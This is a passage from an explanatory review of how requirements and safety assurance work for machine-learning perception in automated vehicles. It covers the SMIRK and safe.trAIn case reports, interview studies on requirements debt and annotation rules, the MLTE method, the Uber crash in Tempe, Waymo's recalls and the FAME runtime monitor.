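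On the second flight, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made the images darker than the scene looked to the people on board. A finding like this could lead to a new requirement for the camera or a limit on the ambient light. According to the executive summary, the system performed well and the failure cases were well understood, but the summary mentions no resulting change to the requirements or design. It is therefore evidence that a team can take a system through the W-shaped process once, but not that the process turns flight failures into better requirements.

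The German project safe.trAIn worked on obstacle detection for a driverless regional train. It ran from 2022 to 2024 with a budget of about €23 million and 17 partners led by Siemens, according to the trade publication RailTarget. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023), one of its early papers, proposes a cycle in which engineers continuously develop, verify and reassess the train's ML functions. The paper describes a process the project intended to use, not a revision it had made.

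A later paper, *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), describes a method in which engineers work through a list of known concerns about AI for a given component. It applies the method to one component of the train, a network that marks which pixels of an image belong to the track. The example covers three concerns: inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data, and lack of robustness. The paper states that this is not a comprehensive application of the method.

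*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer) reports the project's lessons, including how to connect AI methods with the railways' approval procedures. The project produced and assessed an example safety case that covers only certain functions. According to the German standards institute DIN, the partners developed the driverless system as a concept and validated it in a virtual test field. This is useful preparation for an approval, but it has the usual limits of simulation.

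### Who writes the case reports

The people who report these projects mostly built the systems or developed the process. Borg and colleagues assessed their own demonstrator, and Zeller and Schnitzer work for the company that led safe.trAIn. Six people from the regulator, EASA, and seven from the developer, Daedalean, wrote *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* together (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024). Such authors know details that no outsider could, but they have an interest in showing that the project succeeded.

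Liability affects what industrial case reports can include. SMIRK's industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest legal responsibility. The team removed most of the information about which partner had contributed what, and added warnings against using the system in a real car. Borg and colleagues accept that this compromise weakens their study. A company whose braking system had injured somebody would presumably be far more cautious, so published cases are unlikely to be typical.

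None of these projects also built the same system without the process for comparison, so the reports can show that the work is feasible and where it gets difficult, but not that it made the system safer than ordinary development would have.

### Requirements that fall behind the model

Interviews can cover many more projects than case reports can, including some that no company would describe publicly. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025, mainly about perception systems for cars. The paper reports 13 companies, but its table names only 11.

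They found that written requirements often fall behind the system. They use the term "requirements debt" for the outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements that accumulate when teams postpone work on them. If developers retrain a detector so that it also predicts where a pedestrian will walk, the system needs new limits on how far ahead the detector predicts and how wrong its predictions may be. Unless somebody writes these limits down, testers continue to check the old function.

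Hardware changes cause the same problem. A new camera or lidar changes the range, resolution or field of view that other requirements depend on, and engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines the sensor data. If they postpone this, the written detection range may describe a sensor that the car no longer has. For the braking car, the stopping-distance calculation would still look correct, but the assumption that the car can detect a pedestrian at 35 m would be based on the old camera.

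Requirements also vary between markets. One engineering manager said that the tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, were once the only ones that mattered, but that individual countries now adapt them. A team may therefore maintain several versions of a requirement for the same network. A repair made for one country then needs retesting against every version, which is difficult if nobody knows which version each test belongs to.

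Some of the quotations support only part of this argument. For example, Saeeda and Abraham link postponed testing to a participant's remark that new software can make the same hardware behave differently. The remark shows that systems change, but not that anyone neglected to test them. They also designed their questions around changing requirements, so participants talked about them, as one would expect. The interviews make the mechanism plausible, but they don't show how often it occurs or whether it has led to an accident.

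An earlier Swedish project examined how requirements for a driving function relate to requirements for data and labels. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports seven group interviews on this topic with 19 experts from five companies. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023) covers data, annotation and relations between companies, apparently from the same interviews, so the two papers should count as one body of evidence.

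### Annotation rules as hidden requirements

Annotators follow written rules when they label images, and those rules affect what the network learns. In *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) studied how companies write these rules. They held 19 interviews with 20 participants from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025.

One of their examples is uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. If an annotator decides that the worker doesn't, the braking system behaves differently even though the wording of the requirement hasn't changed. The SMIRK figures show a similar result, but there the team labelled its road worker correctly and left him out of the training data.

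Another participant mentioned the instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object, which annotators interpret in different ways. Suppose a child stands 20 m away with the lower half of their body hidden behind a parked car, and the braking system estimates distance from the height of the bounding box. If the network has learned to box only what is visible, the box is half as tall and the child seems to be 40 m away, whereas a network that has learned to box the whole body can get the distance about right. If the training labels mix the two, the developers can't be sure what error to expect.

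Automatic labels don't entirely solve this. SMIRK's simulator identifies exactly which pixels belong to a pedestrian, but the team still found a questionable bounding box. The pedestrian was mostly outside the picture, and probably a single pixel below the visible arm made the correct box much larger than the one a person would draw, so the test counted the detector's tighter box as a false positive.

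Companies often change their labelling rules in response to a problem. One participant described adding a new property to the labels and sending finished batches back for correction. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues found that annotators don't always receive updated instructions or training when the rules change. A data set may then mix labels made under the old and new rules. A developer who retrains on it might see more errors and blame the network, when the cause is that the rules changed partway through labelling.

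Splitting the work between companies makes this harder to notice. A carmaker may buy its perception system from a supplier that has another company label the images. If the car misses a child in a test, the carmaker has the recording, the supplier has the network, and the labelling company knows how its staff interpreted the rule. One participant said that annotators sometimes don't understand why they are labelling certain things. An annotator who doesn't know that the height of a box affects the braking distance has no reason to ask whether the box should include hidden legs.

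More detailed rules help only up to a point. Participants said that guidelines can't both be concise and cover every unusual case, and that each attempt to define the exceptions reveals more. Besides a good initial rule, teams therefore need a way to record difficult cases and agree on an answer.

One data scientist said that repairing labelling errors caused by a tight budget had cost three times as much as labelling the images properly would have. This is one person's estimate, but it fits other accounts in the study. One team halved the share of labels that people checked by hand and later found misclassifications in the unchecked data. Another saved money on early planning and ended up with poor coverage of rare situations.

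The study is less clear about how common these problems are. It describes traceable, version-controlled guidelines as current practice, but also lists missing version control as a cause of inconsistent labels. Both could be true at different companies. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues deliberately chose leading experts in a small field, so ordinary suppliers may manage their guidelines less carefully than the sample suggests.

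### MLTE and negotiated requirements

MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt") is a process and a software library for teams whose model developers and system engineers work apart. *MLTEing Models* (2023) describes the steps:

1. The developers and the people who will use the model negotiate how well it must perform.
2. The developers test and improve the model until it exceeds the agreed baseline.
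3. A wider group negotiates further requirements, such as robustness, fairness and computing cost.
4. The developers test the model against these as well.
5. The software generates a report of the results for everyone involved.

The library stores the requirements in machine-readable form, so a team can rerun the same tests on each new version. This could have exposed the discrepancy between the 1 and 3 per cent limits in SMIRK, if the test had read its limit from the stored requirement instead of a copy.

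*Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (2024) applies to ML models a way of writing requirements that software architects already use. A quality attribute scenario specifies what happens to the system, under which conditions, how the system should respond and how to measure the response. For the braking car, a scenario could be that a child in a dark coat steps into the road at dusk while the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector must report the child before the car is 21 m away. A developer can turn this into a test, unlike the requirement that "the detector must be robust".

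Several modelling teams have adopted MLTE in an organisation that develops computer vision and prediction models for systems used in the field. Many of the organisation's models had failed during integration, testing or operation, which it attributed to the lack of a systematic testing process. Developers also had to guess what conditions the models would face because the system requirements were vague. After adopting MLTE, developers and product owners said it helped them identify more requirements, reuse test code and find failures before the models went into use. They also said it made developers with a background in data science think about more than model performance.

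This is encouraging, but the paper reporting it also proposes the method, and it gives no failure counts from before and after adoption. The teams adopted MLTE because they were having problems, so they might have improved with any process that made them talk to the system's engineers. That would still be a useful finding, because a regular meeting is easier to introduce than a new tool.

### Tracing requirements to data sets and model versions

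A traceability record connects each requirement to the data, model versions and tests that depend on it. In the braking example, it would link the 21 m limit to the requirement for 2,000 images of children at dusk, then to the version of the data set containing them, the annotation rules in force at the time, the network trained on that data set and the methods used to test it. If someone changes an annotation rule, the team can follow the links to find which networks and test results need review.

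SMIRK includes a table that connects its 12 ML requirements with 19 data requirements. It links the limit on missed pedestrians within 50 m to only one data requirement, that the images must show every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The complete data set meets this requirement, but the development data do not, because the team put each simulated person into only one of its three data sets to keep the tests independent. An engineer who had noticed the missed road worker could have used the table to find the probable cause in minutes.

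The same table also shows how easily a link can be lost, because it omits one of the specification's 20 data requirements. That requirement says that the data must include negative examples as well as pedestrians. It covers the cylinders, which the detector needed to tell people from simple shapes. An engineer who used the table to plan a new data set could leave the cylinders out.

A program could have found the missing requirement by comparing the two lists, but that comparison would not have revealed the problem with the road worker, because every link that concerned him was present. Someone first had to notice that the misses in the row for men were all of one person in work clothes.

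## Failures in service and the changes that followed

Once a system is on public roads, police, school districts and accident investigators record failures that its developers might never have published. US authorities release some of these records, and a few are detailed enough to show whether the fault lay in the machine, the requirement or an assumption about the world.

### The death in Tempe

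On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

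The car did not overlook her. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system tracked her from then on, but it kept changing its classification:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and stationary in turn |
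| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's engineers had designed the system to predict an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Unknown objects got no goal, and the system treated them as stationary. Pedestrians got an explicit goal only near a crosswalk. The system could still predict that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only from their observed movement and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

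Uber's system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, which was a serious gap in the specification. But in the NTSB's timeline the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so correcting only that rule would not have changed its predictions. Discarding her earlier positions did more harm, because several seconds of data showed her moving steadily across the road. Two and a half seconds before the collision, the car was about 48 m from the point of impact, and by the NTSB's figures it could have stopped in about 42 m within the limits on its automatic braking.

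The system predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. The company was worried about false alarms and expected the operator to take over, though the car did not alert her when the suppression began. After that second, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its limits of 7 m/s² for braking and 5 m/s³ for how quickly braking could build up. It was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and started to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Without the one-second delay, the car would still have hit her at more than 50 km/h because its braking could only build up gradually. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the speed at impact to just under 30 km/h.

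The design therefore depended on the domain assumption that the operator was watching the road. She had been streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB found that Uber could have checked recordings of its operators but rarely did, and that it had removed the second operator from its test cars.

The conditions were within the ODD. Uber allowed tests at night and at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and the road was dry and lit. The median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs prohibited crossing. The ten-year crash record for that stretch listed no pedestrian injuries, so a developer who checked only those records would have found no reason to expect people there. But in a one-day count after the crash, the city recorded 66 pedestrians, though a nearby concert had probably raised the number.

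Uber then changed the system so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, and brakes as hard as its limits allow even when this can only make a collision less severe. The company also brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The city replaced the brick path with rocks and added more signs, which makes the old assumption about pedestrians somewhat more accurate, at that spot only.

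Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). This is a useful regression test, but it replays the accident that prompted the changes. It doesn't show how the software would handle a different pedestrian, or how often it would now brake unnecessarily, which was the problem the one-second delay was meant to solve.

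### Four recalls of Waymo's robotaxis

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles files a recall report with the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it can carry out a recall by updating their software or restricting where they drive. The company's recent filings don't identify which parts of the software are learned, but they do show how it responded to failures:

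| Failure | Vehicles | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past a stopped school bus | 3,067 | The machine | More incidents, and an NHTSA inquiry in November 2026 |
| Entering a flooded road | 3,791 | The ODD, as an interim remedy | Final remedy still in development in May 2026 |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | The ODD, then the machine | Similar incidents from October 2026, and a new recall |
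| Losing sight of a police officer directing traffic | 4,488 | The machine | No recurrence reported by late November 2026 |

*School buses.* Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, and the new predictions sometimes triggered this feature when the cars were not in the way. Testing the predictions alone might have missed this regression, because it came from combining them with the older feature.

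Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault, but no collisions. The fix left the requirement to stay stopped unchanged but gave it precedence over the requirement to keep out of the way.

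On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed another school bus with its stop arms extended, this time for a different reason. According to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the design relied on the assistant answering correctly. A possible repair is to keep the car stationary whenever its own sensors still indicate a school bus with active signals.

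NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency also wants to identify what caused the later incidents. The hazard clearly remained, but the monthly rate of incidents could still have fallen a long way, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, whereas almost a year had passed since the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

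*Flooded roads.* On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The failure was in the car's response to the detection, so retraining the detector would not have fixed it.

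On the same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow its ODD, which it calls the "approved scope of operation". The change excluded times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. The cars are driverless, so this restriction does protect people. It also adds the domain assumption that weather data and maps can identify the dangerous roads in time.

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority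 to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first fault would call for better detection and the second for a different planning rule, but the filing doesn't specify how many events had each cause.

The software update addressed both and also made the cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June. The filing does not specify how many construction zones the updated software had to handle correctly before then, in simulation or on the road.

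The problem recurred in the autumn. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November in Waymo's new filing, and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's motor vehicle department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles. Waymo had restricted freeway driving three times in about seven months and had twice lifted the restriction too early.

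*Police signals.* The other recall filed that day involved a failure similar to the one in the Tempe crash. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when one of the officers directing traffic signalled it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The instruction apparently lapsed when the officer was out of sight, much as the Tempe system stopped using an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed. The published accounts don't explain why the software did this, but a testable requirement follows easily: a signal to stop stays in force until an officer gives another one or stops directing traffic. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November, six months after the collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

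### Near misses, exposure and vague remedies

School-bus violations are unusually easy to count because some buses carry cameras that film every car passing an extended stop arm. Even so, Waymo linked 12 citations to its software fault, while school officials recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, possibly over different periods. By contrast, a self-driving car that passes too close to a cyclist at night may leave no record outside the company, and the company may not notice either if its software classified the encounter as normal.

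The number of stopped school buses the cars encountered is also missing. If each of the 3,067 cars met one a week, 12 citations in seven weeks would mean about one per 1,800 encounters. If each met only one a month, it would be about one in 400. Without this figure, nobody can calculate a failure rate, tell how much a repair has reduced it, or compare it with the rate for human drivers. Five other vehicles also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, so people break this rule too, but one bus stop isn't enough to tell who breaks it more often.

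Recall reports describe remedies only in outline. "Improve the recognition of freeway construction zones" could mean new training images, a lower detection threshold or better maps, so engineers at another company could not copy the repair from that description. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause of the defect empty in all three filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, although it explains the school-bus fault elsewhere in the report. After the flooding recall, NHTSA wrote to Waymo asking for an amended report describing the final remedy.

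### Finding failure conditions during operation

A developer with its own fleet has much better data than the public record provides, but people can label only a tiny fraction of it. If 3,000 cars drive ten hours a day and process ten images a second, they produce more than a billion images daily, so the developer has to decide which recordings to keep.

A vehicle can automatically save a recording when something suspicious happens, such as hard braking, a call to remote assistance, or a disagreement between camera and radar. These triggers work without a correct label. In Tempe, the system's classification of the same object changed many times in about four seconds. A trigger for repeated changes in classification would have saved that recording, and probably any earlier, harmless ones of the same kind.

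Another way is to look for inputs that differ from the training data by some measure. SMIRK's anomaly detector does this, and it rejected many images of the road worker. If its developers had used it only to select recordings, those mistakes would have been helpful, because the car could still have braked and the engineers would have received pictures of a kind of pedestrian they had left out. The method can't select failures that look familiar, so a team should also label a random sample of ordinary recordings, which it needs anyway to estimate failure rates.

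Developers can also run a new version in a car without giving it control, which is often called shadow mode. The new version receives the same sensor data as the version driving the car, and engineers examine the moments when the two would act differently. Shadow mode could probably have exposed the school-bus regression during term time, since the older software would have stayed behind the bus while the new release planned to drive on. It can't expose a mistake that both versions make. Like an open-loop test, it also can't show what would happen if the new version's decisions were carried out.

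### FAME: feeding violations back to the specification

Besides selecting recordings, a runtime monitor can trigger a safe response when something is wrong. Its rules can come from a formal proof, as with TaxiNet, or engineers can write them directly from safety requirements. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) proposes the second approach in a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). FAME targets "silent failures", in which a network gives a wrong answer with high confidence and no error message.

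Engineers begin with the hazard analysis and write rules in signal temporal logic, which is similar to the notation VerifAI uses for requirements. One of the paper's examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F₍₀,₀.₁₎(conf > 0.8))

G means "always" and F means "at some point within the stated interval", here 0.1 seconds. The detector's confidence must therefore exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever a pedestrian is less than 30 m away. The engineers try to break the rules in simulation with sensor faults, fog and glare, and adjust the thresholds. A program then turns the rules into monitoring code.

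If the detector breaks a rule on the road, the car can stop, switch to a backup or slow down. The monitor also saves the input, the output and the rule. Engineers can use these records to retrain the network, improve the safe response, or revise the rule if it was too strict or didn't fit the ODD. Revising the rule has the same weakness as REAL's test of admissible failures, because a team that wants fewer violations can loosen it.

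Yang and Wang tested a monitor on the YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA simulator. The monitor checked whether any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 m ahead had a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1 per cent as much computing time as the detector.

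The detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 79 to 99 per cent. More importantly, the researchers defined a failure as a violation of the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high rate was to be expected. One of the failures the monitor caught involved a pedestrian on a pavement, partly hidden by a mailbox. The detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames, but it detected the person throughout. If the car had made an emergency stop each time this happened, the monitor would have caused needless braking of the kind Uber was trying to avoid. The paper counts false alarms only in the ordinary scenarios, where there were none in 100 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate of 3.6 per cent, or one in every 28 runs. The paper also doesn't report whether any safe response prevented a collision.

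In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang treat this as a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that an object which is truly a pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. This feeds the failures back into the specification, but they didn't test the new rule or retrain the network. A monitor on a real road couldn't apply the rule as written because it would have no ground truth to compare with the detector's output. Engineers would need a substitute that the monitor can check, for example that an object which has been walking can't be reclassified as a statue, or that lidar must confirm that a supposed statue isn't moving.

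The original rule can miss failures in a similar way, because it begins with "any object classified as a pedestrian" and the detector does the classifying. In one scenario, glare made the detector lose a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor caught the failure because the detector had found the same person moments earlier. If the glare had been there from the start, the detector would not have found the person and the monitor would have reported no violation. The rule would also have detected no violation in Tempe, where the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. A monitor can catch such failures only if it has information that doesn't come from the component it is checking. Radar is a better source of that information than a second camera network trained on the same images, which may well miss the same people. Radar can detect something solid in the car's path and trigger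 braking without classifying the object.
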